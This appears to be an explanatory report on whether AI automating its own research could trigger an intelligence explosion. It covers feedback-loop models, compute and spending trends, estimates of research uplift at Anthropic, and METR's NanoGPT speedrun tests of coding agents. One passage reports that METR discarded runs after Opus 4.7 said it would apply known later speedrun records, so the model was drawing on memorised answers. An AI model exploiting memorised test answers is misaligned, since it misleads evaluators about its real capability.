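| Spending | Revenue, or the prospect of it | A company buys or rents more chips | Months, if the chips exist |
| Chip design | Chips that do more computation per dollar | Manufacturers produce the new chips and data centres install them | Years |
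| Chip production | Faster manufacturing and construction | Builders finish factories, data centres and power supplies | Years |

Hardware loops are an old idea. Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

The spending loop is the fastest, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is "self-evidently" under way in individual companies. A single company that earns more can buy more chips without raising their price much. If all AI companies earn more, they bid against each other for chips, and once demand exceeds production, the loop can increase total compute only as fast as manufacturers can make more chips.

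Human population growth followed a similar loop. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. In his model, more people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. The link between better technology and population growth weakened when richer societies began to have fewer children. Nothing comparable stops a company from spending extra revenue on chips, although chips may become scarce.

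Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth models neglect the time it takes to complete one cycle of a feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. Suppose each generation of AI-designed chips takes two years to design, manufacture and install, and the first generation doubles compute, the second multiplies it by 4, and the next three by 8, 16 and 32. After ten years, compute is about 33,000 times its starting level. Growth is faster than exponential, but compute is still finite on every date because each generation takes two years.

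Compute could become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero. If the first generation took 24 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 48 months. But the eighth generation would have to go from design to installation in less than a week. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can't get any shorter. Factories probably reach that point earlier than software does.

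### Weak loops that add up

A software loop and a hardware loop can together sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) from a model of several research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

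An invented example with two sectors shows how the loops combine. Suppose 1% better software raises the flow of new software improvements by 0.7%, and 1% better hardware does the same for new hardware improvements. Each sector on its own slows down, because its flow of improvements grows more slowly than its stock. Now suppose 1% better software also raises the flow of hardware improvements by 0.4%, and 1% better hardware raises the flow of software improvements by the same amount. When both stocks grow by 1%, both flows grow by 1.1%, so progress accelerates because the flows now grow faster than the stocks.

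The links between software and hardware have to work in both directions. If better software raises the flow of hardware improvements by 0.4% but better hardware raises the flow of software improvements by only 0.1%, the combined strength is 0.9 and progress slows down. In general, economists measure the combined strength by putting all the links into a matrix and calculating its dominant eigenvalue. An acceleration sustains itself if that number exceeds one.

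Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of tasks automated in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot yet do don't change this if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold research back.

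Ord gives two reasons for caution about the six years. First, he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, so the date is better read as a time by which something outside the model must take over. Second, the date depends on the form of the equation. Economists usually make progress proportional to a power of A, and in such equations any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity in finite time. But if dA/dt = A log A, with time in years, A grows faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Starting from 10, it reaches about 520 after one year and 24 million after two.

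Another objection is that adding researchers may not keep speeding up research at the rate models assume. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that in standard models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion, however many there already are. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI considers unlimited division implausible, though it still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. The objection also applies to extra chips, insofar as laboratories use them to run more copies of an AI researcher they already have.

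### Three channels in numbers

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same theory to AI companies. In their version, an acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of three channels add up to more than one. In the core channel, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help improve the algorithms further. The other two channels depend on the revenue that more capable models bring in. In one, revenue buys training compute and data, which make the next models more capable even if the algorithms stay the same. In the other, it buys compute for experiments and for automated researchers that improve the algorithms.

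The next table gives an example with invented elasticities. In this example, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 1% and, through earlier discoveries alone, raises the flow of new algorithmic improvements by 0.5%. A 1% gain in capability raises that flow by 0.25% and revenue by 0.2%.

| Channel | Further elasticities assumed | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and capability | None | 0.25 × 1 / (1 − 0.5) | 0.50 |
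| Revenue to training compute and data | Capability rises 1% with 1% more training compute and 0.25% with 1% more data | 0.2 × (1 + 0.25) | 0.25 |
| Revenue to experiments and automated researchers | New algorithmic improvements rise 0.5% with 1% more experimental compute and 0.25% with 1% more inference compute | 1 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.25) | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 1.05 |

Each channel alone is well below 1, but the total is slightly above 1. Dividing by 1 − 0.5 accounts for past discoveries making new ones easier. The total is sensitive to how much capability raises revenue. If a 1% gain in capability raised revenue by 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the total would fall to about 0.78.

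The condition assumes that 1% more revenue leads to 1% more new chips and data. This is reasonable for one company but doubtful for the whole industry when factories are full. If higher prices meant that 1% more revenue bought only 0.5% more chips and data, the contributions of both money channels would halve and the total would again be about 0.78. A chip shortage can therefore stop an acceleration even when demand for AI is strong.

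The money channels also require broad capabilities. If systems became much better at improving algorithms but no better at work that customers pay for, only the core channel would operate. Cunningham and colleagues focus on that channel in their data analysis, mainly for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Including those loops requires estimating five more elasticities, such as the response of output to capability.

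### Forecasts in which compute grows

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) was an early attempt to combine all these loops in one forecast. Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year. His central guess was that this step requires 10,000 times more effective compute in the largest training run, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

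Effective compute in that run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent, so their growth rates add. In a simple version of the model without help from AI, effective compute first grows 5-fold a year (0.7 factors of ten). Growth slows to 2.5-fold a year (0.4 factors of ten) when developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips that goes to the largest run. At an average of about half a factor of ten a year, takeoff lasts eight years.

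Modeling human investment in more detail, with more bottlenecks, lengthened takeoff to about 12 years. Davidson then let AI automate part of software and hardware research and raise economic output, which pays for larger training runs. This shortened takeoff to about five years. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random, the median was about three years, partly because some draws made AI research easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the draws gave less than 0.8 years, and another tenth gave more than 12.5.

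Most of the takeoffs shorter than a year combine a small gap with a rapid rise in the share of chips used for one training run. They depend on reallocating existing chips, so they don't require new factories. The model ignores delays in developing and deploying AI, a serious omission for its hardware loops. Davidson allowed for these delays in his own probabilities, which have a median of three years and give a 20% chance of more than ten.

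In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson explains why he expected spending to rise. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research, so investing a tenth of the extra output in these two areas would increase that spending more than eightfold. He expected effective compute in training runs to grow more than 5-fold a year during takeoff, and possibly 100-fold.

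In this model, a takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years if the difficulty of full automation is held fixed. The delay occurs because partly capable AI appears later and has less time to speed up research.

Compute has since grown faster than the simple version assumes. If the largest training runs grow 3.3-fold a year, as total capacity has, and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A 10,000-fold increase would then take four years instead of eight, even without help from AI. The table compares this framework with three later models.

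| Model | Treatment of compute | Main result | Effect of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Spending and computation per dollar both grow, and AI speeds them up | Median takeoff of three years | Without AI help, the gap takes about 6 years at the initial rate and 10 at the slower one |
| Davidson and Houlden | Constant after full automation | Three years of progress within one year in about 60% of runs | None, since growth is zero by assumption |
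| Whitfill and colleagues | Follows OpenAI's spending projection, which slows after about 2028 | One-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 | 2029 if compute keeps to its earlier trend |
| Davidson and colleagues | Research in other sectors and higher output feed back into AI progress | Singularity within six years in one simulation | Stronger loops outside software reduce the strength that software needs |

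### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues derive their forecast from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of leading AI systems and the compute used for research and training both grew at roughly constant rates. In their model, algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, so faster growth in compute raises capability twice, through larger training runs and through better algorithms:

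growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, with algorithms unchanged. If e, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. At OpenAI, the time horizon has doubled about once for each doubling of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant on two families of published models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model's compute was split between size and data. The largest models gained somewhat less than the straight line predicts. If that flattening continues, additional compute will produce less progress than the forecast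 assumes. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, which follow the past trend until about 2028 and then slow down. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown in compute growth delays distant milestones more than near ones, because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves after three years, a milestone that was four years away becomes five years away, while one that was eight years away becomes thirteen years away.

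The forecast may exaggerate the delay. It starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but METR later measured a doubling every 131 days since 2023. Unless compute growth sped up by a similar amount, something other than compute contributed to the faster pace. The main model also leaves out research labour. If labour had a one-third weight in research, λ/β were 1, and labour kept growing as fast as compute did before slowing, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by 42% instead of 50%. Automated researchers could make up more of the loss, and a software intelligence explosion would invalidate the forecast.

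### How long the supply can keep growing

Better chips account for a small part of the 3.3-fold yearly growth in computing capacity. Computation per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 2.5-fold a year to produce the rest. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies already invest a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

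Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long. If the industry started at $500 billion a year on chips and grew its spending at that rate, it would be spending $100 trillion a year, roughly the whole world's annual output, in less than six years. Electricity may run short before money does, and Cunningham and colleagues list it with capital and general economic growth as a possible constraint. A shortage would limit how many chips companies could use, even if they could afford more.

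If spending on chips stopped growing, compute would grow by about 30% a year as chips improved. The automated laboratory in the first example would then improve its algorithms only about 1.7-fold a year in the long run, slower than the present rate. To avoid this, AI would have to raise economic output quickly enough to pay for many more chips, or make chips better or cheaper much faster than people have.

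## How strong the feedback loop is today

AI has improved quickly while chips, staff and spending all grew, so we cannot tell from the pace of progress alone whether it would keep accelerating if these stopped growing. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the software feedback loop from published data.

### The three-part condition

They combine human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute into one quantity, research effort. Progress accelerates if the direct effect of past discoveries and the effect through more capable models add up to more than one. In the symbols of the growth equation, that is:

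(1−β) + λ × ε_R × ε_C > 1

Here ε_R is the response of research effort to capability, the proportional gain in effort from one more ECI point. The response of capability to efficiency, ε_C, is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. Subtracting (1−β) from both sides and dividing by β gives the three-part condition:

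λ/β × ε_R × ε_C > 1

The ratio λ/β is again the return to research, but it differs from r in the fixed-compute models because research effort now includes compute.

Strictly, this tests only whether efficiency is accelerating. For capability to accelerate too, each gain in efficiency must keep adding about as many ECI points as before. Cunningham and colleagues think this condition holds, because ECI scores have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

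### Fifteen per cent per point

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each grown about threefold a year. They use 6.5 for ε_C, the slope of the regression that gave 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute. ε_R must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

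Almost no direct evidence exists for ε_R, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the history of coding agents. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. If research effort also rose fourfold, each point raised it by ln(4)/16, or about 9%.

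The strength of the loop would then be 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. The strength would have reached 1 if the uplift over the same 16 points had been about 12-fold. Both figures follow from the calibration but do not appear in the paper.

With a loop strength of 0.56, a 1% gain in efficiency would lead to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If chips and staff kept growing at the same pace, efficiency would eventually grow at least 2.3 times as fast as it would without help from AI, though its growth would not keep accelerating.

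Whitfill and Cunningham (METR note, 2026) call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How easily the threshold moves

The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is disputed. The next table recalculates the threshold for the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, keeping research inputs tripling each year and ε_C at 6.5. The threefold row is their own calibration, and the other rows are simple arithmetic.

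| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier training runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (the whole development process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (a higher estimate for the whole process) | 2.10 | 7% |

If the rate is tenfold, as Anson Ho estimates, the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% from Anthropic's reported uplift would exceed that, so the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself.

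But tenfold growth in algorithmic efficiency a year is hard to reconcile with an ε_C of 6.5. Together they imply that algorithms add about 15 ECI points a year. Training compute has historically grown 4- to 5-fold a year, which would add another 9 or 10 points, for a total of about 25. The actual gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 was 20 points in about fourteen months, or roughly 17 points a year. Threefold growth in efficiency fits much better, since it would add about 7 points, for a total of 16 or 17. If efficiency does grow tenfold a year, each gain in efficiency probably adds fewer ECI points, which raises the threshold again.

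This check has its own weakness, because there is little data on training compute after 2024. If training compute has grown more slowly since then, algorithms must account for more of the 17 points. In the extreme case, algorithms account for all 17 points and the threshold is about 6%.

Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. If inference makes up 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, total inputs grow about 3.6-fold and the threshold rises to 18%. OpenAI's coding inference has grown even faster, but Cunningham and colleagues left this out of the calibration because they do not know what share of research spending goes to inference.

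They also describe a way to estimate ε_R from that missing figure. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one more ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying this by inference's share of research spending gives ε_R. If the share were 10%, one more point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. Even if a point were worth 30% more inference compute, inference would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. However, the trade-off estimates date from 2023 and combine separate studies of different tasks and models. They may also miss the value of a model that can do things an older model could not do with any amount of inference.

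### What uplift studies measured

Most estimates of uplift come from people judging their own productivity. In 2025, METR instead ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that early-2025 AI tools made them less productive. Those tools are now far out of date, but the trial is still relevant as a starting point because Cunningham and colleagues cite it when they assume no clear uplift in February 2025.

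In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a higher figure from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

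If Anthropic had not limited the question in this way, the answers could have included work that was worth doing only because it had become quick to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so the time saved greatly overstates the fixes' value to the company.

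Even with that limit, fourfold is probably too high. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company also had a commercial interest in impressive figures. Fortune (2026) reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the poll.

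Research effort depends on experiments as well as labour, so even an accurate estimate of staff uplift would overstate the gain in research effort. With Ho and Whitfill's one-third weight on labour, a fourfold rise in effective labour raises research effort by only about 60%. The table converts each reported uplift into a gain per ECI point, assuming the uplift built up evenly over the same 16 points.

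| Uplift | Evidence | Gain per point if effort rises as much as uplift | Gain per point if labour has a one-third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | METR's survey, low end | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2-fold | METR's survey, high end | 4% | 1.4% |
| 4-fold | Anthropic's poll | 9% | 3% |
| 12-fold | None (needed to reach the threshold) | 15% | 5% |

The division also combines Anthropic staff's judgments of Mythos Preview with the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller than 9%.

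But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they think ε_R is still rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. The surveys are too few and too different to show when the gain came.

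A randomised trial could resolve much of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how much more productive researchers become when they get a more capable model. This would estimate ε_R directly, whereas existing surveys compare the latest model with no AI. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

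### What laboratories count

Anthropic also publishes counts of what Claude does, and some of these rise faster than the reported uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly completed the task without needing correction.

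The company has also tested research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model that could see how the session turned out compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

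Cunningham and colleagues list this result among the best evidence for acceleration, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In a second set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares two models on the same kind of moment.

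Anthropic's index of AI-led research is closer to the input that intelligence explosion models require. It estimates the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that this share rose from 1% to 26% over about half a year ending in August 2026. Anthropic used its own language models to rate the work, so this figure is self-reported too.

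How much AI raises output depends on both the share of work it does and how much it speeds up the rest. If AI did 26% of the staff's work without taking any of their time, and gave no help with the rest, the same people could do about 1.35 times as much. For total output to rise fourfold, AI would also have to make them about three times as fast at the remaining 74%. The index therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the poll, but its rapid rise suggests that an estimate based on a March 2026 survey may already be out of date.

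### Conflicting readings

The technologist Ramez Naam concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The spending method gives the same range if inference takes 10% of research budgets, though that share is a guess. On the scale used above, Naam's range corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. At that strength, efficiency would eventually grow only about 11% to 25% faster than it would with chips and staff alone, compared with more than twice as fast at a strength of 0.56.

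Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's other arguments. Naam argues that OpenAI's data suggest AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each further gain takes more capability, compute and money because of diminishing returns. Naam also sees no sign yet that AI progress has accelerated. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith cites, agree about diminishing returns but think that progress has sped up and that each unit of progress is becoming more expensive.

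A METR report on Anthropic contradicts Naam's claim that there has been no acceleration. According to Smith, METR found that progress at the company accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This is stronger evidence than a staff poll because it is based on measured capability and rules out one rival explanation. But it relies on Anthropic's internal capability index and data that outsiders can't check. It also doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, since a loop with a strength well below 1 can speed up progress while the numbers of staff and chips are growing.

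Chan and colleagues think that gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this and did not measure it separately. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, so concern about an intelligence explosion extends beyond the AI laboratories.

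For their own calculation of progress after full automation, they average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

That result leaves out limits on compute and data. Ho and Whitfill's correction for scarce experiments would lower r from 1.39 to 0.46, so progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and consider the evidence on compute mixed.

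AI researchers also disagree about which limits matter most. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some who mentioned compute expected engineers to overcome the limit by building more computing capacity, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth.

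A more common theme, in 15 interviews, was the difference between having research ideas and carrying them out. Both optimists and sceptics often expected ideas to be harder to automate than execution. Two interviewees said the hard part is validating ideas, since AI can easily produce many but has trouble telling good ones from bad. If they are right, more inference compute will help less than one would expect from the number of extra AI researchers it can run, because someone still has to choose which ideas to test with a limited number of experiments.

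Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. Company researchers said they had personally watched earlier objections fail, while sceptics replied that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

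Field and colleagues do not claim their sample is representative. They invited 182 people, and some of those who accepted had published on self-improving AI or been recommended by other participants. The interviews predate the rapid rise in AI-led work at Anthropic in 2026, so some of the sceptics may have since changed their minds.

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Such full automation need not triple the pace of progress.

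## Engineering tasks that a computer can score

Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought the hard part of automating research is telling good ideas from bad ones. A computer can do this for some engineering problems. For example, if the aim is to make code run faster, a program can run each new version, check that its output is correct and time it.

Most of the reported successes use a loop in which a language model proposes a change to the code, a program scores the result, and the system keeps the best versions for the model to change again. Each round uses inference compute to write the code and experimental compute to test it, but no staff time.

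### AlphaEvolve and its successors

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and announced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, a program that assigns the scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the rest of the process to natural selection. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its collection, and Gemini writes altered versions of them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores join the collection. To avoid filling the collection with variations on one idea, the system also keeps programs that differ in length or complexity, or lets several populations evolve separately.

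Google reported that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel used in training Gemini run 23% faster, and that it found a scheduling rule for data centres that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute (cited in Cunningham and Shetty, 2026, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*). The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) adds hardware circuit design and compiler-generated code to the list of uses.

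Both gains are valuable to a company of Google's size, but they are small compared with the growth rates in intelligence explosion models. If the kernel took up 5% of a training run's time, a 23% speed-up would shorten the whole run by about 1%. The world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, or 0.7% about every two days.

The loop also needs more human work than its description suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules. They discovered many constraints only when they saw the first results.

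Other developers have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google's software. Cunningham and Shetty also describe TTT-Discover, a system from January 2026 that keeps training its model while it works on a problem. It made a kernel used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best humans but was "executed better".

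In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for about two days on a single chip. Each test took around five minutes. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, though he said they were not yet novel research.

People tend to publish successes like these and leave out the failures. They also rarely report what the same gain would have cost with human engineers.

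### A contest with a record of human effort

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows that comparison. Contributors try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

In April 2026, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Together, these records gave a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques borrowed directly from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted techniques 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. One of the inventions was Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, which developers of much larger models later adopted.

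Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but one system found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The teams did not disclose how much compute the systems used or how many attempts failed.

METR returned to the contest in July to estimate the labor cost of the human contributors' progress (METR (2026)). Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimate, based on the code changes for all the records, was 10 hours per 1%. METR raised this to 16 because the model's estimates for the six records were well below the contributors' recollections. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

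That price applies only to records since January 2025. Earlier gains cost about $200 per 1%, because most used techniques others had already developed. METR considers the estimates highly uncertain and probably too low, partly because they leave out much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas.

The price barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equation, that implies a β near zero, meaning ideas were not getting noticeably harder to find. If β stayed near zero, r would be far above 1. But the evidence covers only one doubling of speed, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

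### Six models with $10,000 each

METR then gave six AI models the same problem. Each started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and worked alone for up to five days. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000, which covered both the model and the chips it used for experiments.

METR compares agents with people by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. An agent that gains 1% for its first $2,500 and nothing afterwards has a horizon of $2,500, because people would also have gained 1% for that money.

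| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5.2 and one other model | At least 0.2%, implied by the horizon | $600 to $3,300 |
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |

If Opus 4.8 used its full budget, each 1% gain cost about $6,700, compared with $10,000 for GPT-5.5 and $2,500 for people. Opus 4.8's total gain equaled about 24 hours of human work.

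Experiments took up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, because every agent had constant access to 32 chips and probably used them inefficiently. The two human contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all of theirs. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". So people in this contest needed far fewer experiments than the agents for each gain. METR expects that better software around the agents would lower the cost but not raise the largest speed-up they reach.

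The horizons also depend heavily on the uncertain cost of human work. If a 1% gain from human work cost $1,000, the horizons of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would fall to $120 and $160. If it cost $10,000, they would rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The study also measured only agents working alone. A person who uses an agent for the parts it does well might do better than either would alone. In a separate pilot, METR gave people eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with the help of Fable 5 or Opus 4.6.

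### From 3-fold to 52-fold at Anthropic

A test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases seems to contradict these results. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass fixed correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

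How quickly people can speed up training depends heavily on the code they start with. Cutting training time to a quarter takes about 138 successive 1% reductions. At the speedrun's recent rate of 16 hours per reduction, a person would need about 2,200 hours. On Anthropic's code, a person needs at most eight hours for the same 4-fold speed-up, so an hour of human work achieves roughly 300 to 550 times as much there. Anthropic warns that its measured speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and does not represent that of a real training run.

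An early starting point can also let a model use answers it has already seen. METR first started its agents from record 12, when training took about five minutes. Opus 4.7 then wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some from later records, so METR discarded those runs. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed knowledge of any.

The starting point therefore explains much of the gap between 52-fold and 1.5%, but not the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold, since Anthropic gave each model the same test. Part of that rise could come from newer models having seen more published optimisation work in training. Even so, the models went from slightly below what a researcher achieves in a working day to far above it, which is a large improvement at this kind of task. Anthropic did not report how long a person would need to reach 52-fold, so its test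 does not show how much human labour Mythos Preview could replace.

### Why a second run adds little

If an agent can gain 1.5% for a few thousand dollars, running it ten times will not gain 15%. Cunningham and Shetty explain why by comparing an algorithm to an apple tree and each possible improvement to an apple. People can eventually reach every apple. An agent picks faster but reaches only the lower branches, so once those are bare, a second agent with the same reach finds almost nothing.

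In their model, the share of apples still on the tree is

h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−h) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term covers the low branches, where both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high branches, where only people pick.

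Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. With invented rates, the shares found are:

| Spending | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $50,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $100,000 | 40% | 63% |
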